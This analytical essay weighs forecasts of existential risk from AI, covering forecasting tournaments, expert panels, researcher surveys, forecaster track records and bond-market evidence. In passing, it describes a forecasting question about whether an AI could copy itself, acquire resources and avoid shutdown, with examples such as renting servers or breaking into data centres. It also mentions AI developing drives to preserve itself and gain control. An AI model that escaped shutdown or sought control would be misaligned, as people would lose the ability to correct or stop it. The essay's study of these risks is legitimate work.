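The tournament's report, Karger's *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), describes "minimal convergence" between the groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their existing views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else would be.

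The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence. Anyone who believes that AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable should expect a few fairly ordinary years before a dangerous period. The overestimates are better evidence because they show that the worried participants misunderstood their opponents, but those participants could still be right about AI.

The same problem affects the finding that participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median for extinction caused by AI was 0.088%. Their skill at predicting others is weak evidence that their own estimates are accurate, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In a group where most estimates are low, those with low estimates will predict the group well whether or not the group is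 right.

Several participants blamed the format. One reported spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and they debated in comment threads rather than in conversation. Peter McCluskey, another participant, admitted that he had half forgotten that smart people regarded recent AI progress as hype, and that he was unprepared to argue the opposite. If these were the main obstacles, a smaller group with more time and better conversations should have come closer to agreement.

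### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023. They invited back 11 tournament participants, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1%. They set these sceptics against 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended most of the concerned group.

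Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for questions that might settle the dispute. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

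| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| One of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
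| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that politicians and the public had started to take the danger more seriously since the release of GPT-4, so news changed their estimates more than argument did. Another lowered theirs after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

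By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for the disagreement among these 22 people. But the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% doesn't measure how far superforecasters and experts usually differ.

### Questions that would move each side

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 "cruxes", questions that might change someone's estimate for 2100, most of which would have an answer by 2030. To judge a crux, a forecaster estimates the chance of each answer and the chance of catastrophe given that answer. The average of these estimates of catastrophe, weighted by the chance of each answer, must equal the forecaster's current estimate.

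Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant whose estimate is 25%. A piece of good news with a 20% chance of arriving would lower the estimate to 6.2%. If it didn't arrive, the estimate would rise to 29.7%, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. Their example sceptic starts at 1% and would rise to 3.37% after the more alarming answer to a question, or fall to 0.41% after the other. The more alarming answer has a Bayes factor of about 3.5 for the sceptic, but still leaves an estimate well below anything the concerned group would accept.

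One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimates because they wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group, who would have expected such abilities by then. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

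Even this question may not have a clear answer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what avoiding shutdown would require. An AI system might only have to rent servers from several companies and start a new copy whenever someone deleted an old one, or it might have to break into well-defended private data centres, which is far harder.

Other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power. Most questions about AI's near-term economic effects or next capabilities didn't change either side's views much, although people often argue about them. Each side also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds.

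### What was left of the disagreement

Both sides expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every person, and how well society would respond.

These differences came from the two groups' starting points, both of which were outside views. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

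The two groups also put the burden of proof in different places. The concerned group was willing to act on an argument with several theoretical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict anything and wanted demonstrations. The sceptics' rule has served forecasters well on ordinary questions, where clever theories often fail. That rule works for AI only if dangerous systems give some warning while people can still stop them. The two sides disagree about whether they will, so neither can use its rule to refute the other.

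The two groups came closest to agreeing about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the other group 40%, that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. Spread evenly over time, the sceptics' figure would imply about a 2.7% chance by 2100. Several sceptics thought their own numbers worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

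The sceptics' 0.12% is also narrower than it sounds, because the main question didn't cover futures in which AI takes permanent control but the economy keeps running and more than a million people survive. The figure is therefore not their estimate of disempowerment. The same reader of the summary thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

### The panel in 2026

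*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a newer project with many more experts. Its panel includes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who make forecasts about AI every month, as well as about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about AI catastrophe in almost the same terms as the 2022 tournament.

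The scenarios that panellists considered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) include a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

| Experts' median for AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
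|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert's estimate for 2100 is now 5%, compared with 12% among the tournament's AI specialists. The two groups are mostly different people, and the tournament drew heavily on a community that already feared AI, so the lower figure doesn't mean experts have become less worried. A broader panel might well have given a lower figure in 2022 too.

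Assuming faster progress raises the experts' estimate for 2100 fivefold. In 2022, assuming that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by a similar factor, but from a much lower starting point. Two people can therefore agree on the factor by which faster progress raises the risk and still give very different estimates.

Experts who gave lower estimates often expected smaller disasters to prompt strict rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The panel also forecast these smaller disasters, defined as events driven by AI that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if one happens, there is a 50% chance it will come by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% to 35% by that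 date. They most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

These forecasts are inconsistent with treating an AI catastrophe as just an unusually large accident. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would kill about 17 million times as many people as an accident that kills 50. If AI disasters became rarer with size as fast as Steinhardt's historical disasters did (α ≈ 1), a 62% chance of the smaller event by 2050 would imply about a 1 in 17 million chance of the catastrophe. The experts' 2% would require an α of about 0.23, an extraordinarily heavy tail. The experts must be thinking of some process that produces enormous disasters directly, so their 2% is an inside view of AI rather than an extrapolation from accidents.

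It is less clear whether experts and superforecasters now agree about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's written summary gives both groups' medians for the smaller disasters but only the experts' for the larger one. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about the smaller disasters, and both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But in 2022 the two groups also agreed about many short-run developments, and their extinction estimates still differed eightfold. The panel's experts, at 5%, are closer to the 2022 superforecasters' 2.13% than the tournament's AI specialists were, but that comparison mixes different people and different years, so it doesn't show that superforecasters have changed their estimates.

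### Surveys of AI researchers

Larger surveys include researchers who would never join a panel. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, calls the AI Impacts survey the largest. It covered thousands of authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, so the median must have been 10% or lower. These surveys are less exposed than the tournament to the influence of one movement, but most people who receive them don't reply. Only 17% did in 2022, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also didn't have to defend their numbers, and they spent far less time on them than the tournament's participants did.

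Field sent a survey to 1,090 people to learn why researchers differ, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, and that the risk of catastrophe was exaggerated. The other group thought of future AI as something more like a species, which would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

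About 43% of the sample agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The clusters therefore did not divide people neatly into those who cared about the danger and those who didn't.

The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being turned off. Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts better.

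That advice assumes that people worry less because they know less, but the causation could also run the other way. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and safety researchers are paid to. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The sceptics of 2023 are also a strong counterexample, because their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points after a median of 80 hours spent reading the arguments, questioning specialists and learning to explain the other side's case. Unfamiliarity may explain why many researchers have never thought much about catastrophe, but people who have studied the arguments closely still disagree about how much a theoretical case can show.

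## What track records say about whom to believe

Someone with no settled view of the arguments about AI could adopt the estimate of whichever group has forecast better in the past. Superforecasters are the obvious candidates, because researchers picked them for their accuracy. In 2022 they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, while AI specialists put it at 12%.

### The case for superforecasters

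Tetlock and Mellers identified the most accurate 2% of the volunteers in their forecasting project and had them work in teams (*Asking Better Questions*, 2023). Contests like this one use the Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and what happened, so lower is better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

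Superforecasters' habits also seem well suited to a subject full of frightening stories. Tetlock found that mindset mattered more than expertise, and that the best forecasters took chance seriously and changed their minds when the facts changed. People who start from base rates are less likely to think an AI takeover is probable just because an account of it is vivid.

Clancy argues in detail for believing superforecasters over experts on the risk from engineered pandemics. He calculated that the experts' answers implied a yearly extinction risk 143 times as high as the superforecasters' answers did, and he put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about 3 in 4. Most of his reasoning would apply equally to AI.

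Clancy relies partly on how well participants in the 2022 tournament predicted each other's forecasts. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. He infers that the people who best understand their opponents' arguments are less worried. But unworried people would find a mostly unworried group easy to predict even if the group were wrong.

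Clancy also suspects that the experts are pessimists by temperament. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least concerned third gave 0.01%, though opinions about AI should have little bearing on the risk of natural disasters. Clancy finds it plausible that pessimists choose to study catastrophes, but sees no reason why excessive optimists would do well in forecasting tournaments, where their mistakes would show.

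The difference does suggest that temperament affects the estimates, but it doesn't show which group is wrong. The Toba eruption happened 74,000 years ago, and one such eruption in that time implies a chance of about 0.1% of another between 2022 and 2100. Nobody knows whether an eruption of that size would kill a tenth of humanity today. If it would, the worried participants' estimates were about right and the unworried participants' estimates were about ten times too low.

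Clancy's last piece of evidence is experts' past forecasting record. For a 2014 report, Gary Ackerman asked futurists and biosecurity experts how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their low estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks, the middle estimates to 2.75 and the high estimates to 5.4. There was apparently one attack. If attacks are independent, exactly one attack is about twice as likely under the low estimates as under the middle ones, and about 15 times as likely as under the high ones. This favours the less worried experts, but a factor of two is small, and Clancy calls the evidence scant.

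### The first 38 results

Clancy was writing in 2024, before anyone had scored the tournament. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 short-range questions about AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. They reported the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate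 than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
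| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Counting them as a single result gives a factor of about 3. The experts were closer than the superforecasters, but they also thought each outcome less likely than not.

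Superforecasters did better than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They expected less change than experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

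The participants who were most accurate on the 38 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. This weakens Clancy's argument for lower estimates, which relies on skill at predicting other people's forecasts. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had proposed trusting that skill only if it proved useful in ways such as helping to predict real outcomes. But 38 questions measure a person's ability only roughly, so the tournament could easily have missed a modest link between accuracy and views on risk.

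Even a long, strong record on such questions might reveal little about how well someone can judge the chance of AI catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight superforecasters how much the answers to various questions would change their estimates of extinction caused by AI, and scored each question as a percentage of the most information it could provide. The best of the popular AI questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%, while a question about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response scored 6.34%.

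### Forecasts of AI since 2022

More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

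Todd himself forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts on the expert panel he belongs to, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

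Forecasters did better on the effects of AI outside the laboratory. Todd notes that most of them expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so his sample is not neutral. Harford describes how Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, heavily advertised his successes even though his method worked poorly. Company leaders make many public predictions, and an admirer could make their records look better than they are by remembering only the accurate ones. The panel's misses are firmer evidence because the organisers wrote the questions and collected the answers in advance.

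Superforecasters have since changed their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence in 2047, if it comes this century, and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and experts by 2030. Both groups probably still underestimated the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could do at that success rate would be ones that take a person about three and a half hours. METR measured three hours and six minutes in May, before the survey closed.

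Karger and colleagues had expected the most useful people in such tournaments to be those who quickly revise their short-range forecasts, rather than those who forecast the distant future well. Superforecasters have recently made such revisions. The revisions are also a reason to distrust the figures they gave in October 2022, which rest on a view of AI they no longer hold.

### How much faster progress should raise the risk

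An estimate of AI risk depends on how fast AI will improve and on how dangerous it would be at each speed. The forecasts scored so far concern only the speed, so forecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk.

A simplified example shows how much the speed matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel of experts gave a median 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it is slow. Suppose these are the only possibilities, and p is the chance of rapid progress. Then:

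chance of catastrophe = p × 10% + (1 − p) × 2%

The total probability of catastrophe is 3.6% if p, the probability of rapid progress, is 20%, and 8.4% if p is 80%. Someone who became four times as confident in rapid progress, moving from 20% to 80%, should therefore raise their estimate of catastrophe by a factor of 2.3, or 4.8 percentage points.

The panel's answers suggest that 20% is a reasonable starting point for the chance of rapid progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. This is a forecast of votes, not quite a probability, and the institute reworded its report after readers pointed out the difference. The panel's estimates of catastrophe without any assumption about speed, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, would also fit about a 25% chance of rapid progress. The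 estimate for 2100 would need 38%, but medians from different people don't have to fit together exactly.

The shift from 3.6% to 8.4% is much smaller than the disagreement it might be expected to resolve. In 2022, AI specialists put the probability of catastrophe at 12% and superforecasters put it at 2.13%, a gap of almost ten percentage points. If superforecasters had started with a 20% chance of rapid progress and thought, like the 2026 panel, that rapid progress would make catastrophe five times as likely, raising that chance to 80% would have raised their estimate of catastrophe to only 5.0%. The specialists also underestimated progress, so they would have had to raise their estimate too. The gap in the 2023 study was wider, from 0.12% to 20%, and even certainty about rapid progress could not close it.

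Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens once AI is powerful. The forecasting errors provide some indirect evidence about that. If superforecasters missed the progress because they habitually expect little to change, the same habit may have made them underestimate the danger at any given speed of progress. But AI also gained some abilities decades before many researchers expected, without causing a catastrophe. Anyone who thought those abilities alone would cause one should now be less worried, though most people with high estimates expected the danger to come from more capable systems.

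The link between AI ability and risk can be closer for particular dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The experts thought the risk of a large human-caused epidemic would increase substantially if language models passed certain tests. A forecaster who expected models to pass those tests much later than they do would underestimate the risk in the meantime.

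### Why people measure small probabilities badly

Estimates of extinction have a further problem because people find it hard to put numbers on very small probabilities. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal quotes the public's estimates of extinction caused by AI. The median was 2% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower, when they completed the phrase "1 in X" after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Estimates of extinction in general shifted about as much with the format of the question.

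titotal attributes this drop of nearly six orders of magnitude to anchoring, the tendency of an answer to drift towards whatever numbers a person has in mind. Percentages bring to mind numbers between 1 and 100, while odds bring to mind lotteries. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds, and the surveys can't show which. Framing is less likely to explain the gap between superforecasters and experts, since they answered the same questions in the same format, but it could have pushed both groups' estimates up or down.

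Modesty can also produce bad estimates. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption within 50 years, because 99% confidence that it won't erupt would seem excessive. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. Not knowing a subject doesn't justify giving every frightening event at least a few per cent. But geologists can correct the man's estimate using a record of past eruptions, and nobody has such a record for advanced AI.

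Practice in ordinary tournaments does little to improve these judgments, because they barely affect the scores. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%. The table shows their penalties under the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
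|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |

If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% has a Brier score that is worse than that of one who says 0.1% by an average of only 0.00008 per question. The difference between superforecasters and regular forecasters, 0.146 against 0.195, is hundreds of times larger. A forecaster could therefore round every 0.1% up to 1% and still have an excellent record. The logarithmic score penalizes such errors more, but favouring 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1 would still take about 330 independent questions on which the event didn't happen.

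Karger and colleagues recognised this problem and called for scoring rules that reward fine distinctions between tiny probabilities, and for training in simulated worlds where people could practise judging chances below 1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI is in that range and the specialists' 3% is only a little above it, but nobody in the tournament had shown that they could tell such small chances apart.

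Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and several coauthors called the whole superforecasting programme a "masquerade". *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) replies that it is unclear how people who demand extreme caution can justify it without tacitly judging the probability of rare events. It also concedes that nobody knows how much superforecasting methods improve such judgments. Both points seem right. People who urge extreme caution without giving a number still rely on a judgment of probability, and an excellent record on elections and recessions doesn't show that a forecaster can judge rare events well.

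### Biases in both groups

The experts' numbers might also be too high for reasons other than selection into the field. titotal suggests that safety researchers may want to believe that they are saving humanity rather than fixing technical problems in software. A respected person's early guess can also spread until it becomes the moderate view. If many experts have partly copied one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Clancy adds that experts, unlike superforecasters, may never find out that they are too pessimistic. Specialists who build AI for a living have an incentive to underestimate the risk, since it is more comfortable to believe that their work is safe.

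Superforecasters have a less obvious bias. The 38 results suggest that tournaments can reward people who are too optimistic about catastrophes, though Clancy could see no reason why they would. Assuming that nothing would change did at least as well as the typical participant. A contest made up of such questions rewards people who expect little change, and only a rare upheaval would correct them. Someone who thought every global catastrophe impossible would have been right every time since 1945. Expecting little change usually makes forecasts better, but it is least reliable for an event with no precedent, and it has already led superforecasters to underestimate AI progress.

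General forecasting skill may not carry over to AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that superforecasters' ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to others, and that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own field. Studies so far also can't separate skill from prior opinion. McCaslin and colleagues say that all the participants in their own work were either experts who were very worried about AI or superforecasters who were relatively sceptical. A better test would include AI specialists who aren't worried and superforecasters who have worked on AI for years.

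Clancy's 3 in 4 seems too high for AI, given what the tournament has shown since he wrote. Experts have the better record on AI progress, but the way people enter the field still counts against their estimates of risk, so even odds between the groups are easier to defend. The choice of odds matters less than the sixfold gap between the groups' estimates suggests. Giving the superforecasters' 2.13% a 3 in 4 chance of being right, and the specialists' 12% the remaining chance, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 4.6%. Even odds put it at 7.1%. Even a person who is 90% sure that the superforecasters are right should say 3.1%, almost one and a half times the superforecasters' own estimate.

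## Market prices and AI forecasters as further judges

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament had read each other's comments and many of the same arguments. Investors and AI systems might be more independent judges. Investors bet money on their beliefs about the next few decades, and AI systems can now forecast many ordinary events as well as the best people can. Their forecasts should change an estimate only if they contain something that earlier human forecasts lacked.

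### Why expected extinction should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has less reason to save, and so does someone who expects to be far richer by then. If enough people expect either, borrowers have to offer a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of powerful AI should therefore raise long-term real rates, whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction.

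A dollar lent for t years at a real rate r grows to e^(rt) dollars. Each of those dollars is worth less to the lender than a dollar spent today, because the lender is impatient (at a rate ρ) and might not survive (a hazard rate δ). If spending grows at a rate g, the lender will also be richer by then, so an extra dollar will matter less. The number γ measures how much less. If γ is 1, a person who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. Lending and spending are equally attractive when

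e^(rt) × e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt) × e^(−γgt) = 1

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a version of what economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

With impatience of 1% a year, γ = 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

Now suppose growth stays at 2% but investors see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. The chance of surviving the decade is e^(−10δ) = 0.9, so δ is 1.05% a year and the real rate rises from 3% to about 4.05%. A saver who would have paid $74 today for $100 in ten years will now pay only $67.

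| Extinction risk that investors expect | Percentage points added to the real rate |
|---|---|
| 50% within ten years | 6.9 |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05 |
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14 |
| 3% by 2100 | 0.04 |

The table assumes a constant hazard rate. The last row is the AI specialists' 2022 median, and no one could detect its effect on bond prices. Interest rates can at best show whether investors expect extinction to be both likely and soon.

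Evidence that fear of extinction affects interest rates is scarce. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported finding essentially no studies of the question, so they turned to evidence on individual risks of death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

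The prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors may instead lower real interest rates, because people save more when they fear hard times. This could be true of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so the argument applies to extinction and has little bearing on most smaller catastrophes.

### What interest rates show

At the end of 2022, the real rate on both ten-year and thirty-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were either right to think transformative AI unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or making an enormous mistake. The researchers called their argument the best outside-view evidence available on when such AI would arrive.

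Real rates are much higher now. The ten-year real rate was 2.95% in early December 2026, according to Lange (2026), *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. Ordinary thirty-year bonds yielded about 5.3% on 23 November (Morningstar, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). A week earlier, the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year bonds was 2.2 percentage points, according to figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Subtracting the same gap from the thirty-year yield gives a thirty-year real rate of about 3.1%.

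Both rates are close to the 3% that the Ramsey rule predicts with no effect from AI. But the rule would also have predicted 3% in March 2022, when the ten-year real rate was below −1%. Its errors can be several times larger than the one percentage point that a 10% extinction risk would add to the real rate.

The rule would predict the 1.35-point rise since the end of 2022 if investors had gone from seeing no danger to seeing a 13% chance of extinction within ten years, or if they expected growth to be 1.35 points faster. Ageing populations, government borrowing and central banks also affect rates. The ten-year real rate rose by 0.29 points between 6 and 16 November 2026. If fear of extinction had caused that, investors' estimate of the ten-year risk would have risen by almost three percentage points in ten days.

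Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% a year would far outweigh these other forces. It would if investors were sure of it, but a 10% chance of such growth over the next decade, with 2% growth otherwise, adds only 0.99 points to the ten-year rate. A 10% chance of extinction has nearly the same effect, because in both cases the lender faces a 10% chance that the money will be worth little or nothing to them. Uncertainty about growth also makes people save more, which lowers rates. In Chow and colleagues' version of the rule with uncertainty, a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in yearly growth would lower the real rate by about one point, roughly cancelling the effect of the extinction risk.

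Suppose these other forces typically move the real rate a point above or below the rule's prediction, with normally distributed errors. A rate of exactly 3% is then only 1.7 times as likely if investors see no risk of extinction as if they see a 10% risk within ten years, so the rate barely distinguishes between those two beliefs. But it does show that investors as a group don't expect a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, since that would have added almost seven points to the rate.

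### How bonds respond to new AI models

If investors take the prospect of powerful AI seriously, bond prices should move when they learn that it may come sooner. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The Ramsey rule suggests that news of faster progress should raise yields. Instead, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later.

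The falls came mainly around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. The random dates gave a result at least as extreme as the one for those 17 releases 0.7% of the time when the window was 15 trading days on either side, and 4% of the time when it was 30. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave 3% and 12%. The pattern is therefore probably real, though the evidence is weaker over the longer window.

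The pattern is much harder to interpret. To produce it in a simple model, each release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that yearly chance would have fallen by 2.9 points in total. Investors would have had to start with roughly a 25% chance of an extreme outcome per decade, then give up nearly all of that expectation while AI was improving quickly. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and consider several others.

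Changing fears of extinction cannot be the whole explanation, because the prices of long-term ordinary and inflation-linked bonds changed relative to each other. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect their relative price.

The distribution of wealth might explain why yields fell. If AI enriches shareholders but threatens workers' wages, workers may want more safe savings. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. But Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that rates could rise substantially before such AI arrives if people's share of the AI labour depends on their wealth when it is invented. Other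 economists suggest that rich owners of AI companies would save most of their gains, or that faster growth would make US government debt safer. As long as plausible models predict both rises and falls in yields, neither reveals what investors believe about extinction.

### Whether anyone profits from being right about extinction

People trust market prices partly because investors who know better can profit from other people's mistakes, and their trades correct the price. Chow and colleagues argue that if interest rates are too low, anyone can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise. By their rough estimate, investors could make $1 trillion from such a mistake in US government bonds alone.

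Inferring investors' expectations from interest rates works better for growth than for extinction. An investor who correctly expects rapid growth can make money when rates rise and will be alive to spend it. An investor who correctly expects extinction makes money only if other investors come to agree early enough for the gains to be spent. Otherwise, the only benefit is having spent more beforehand.

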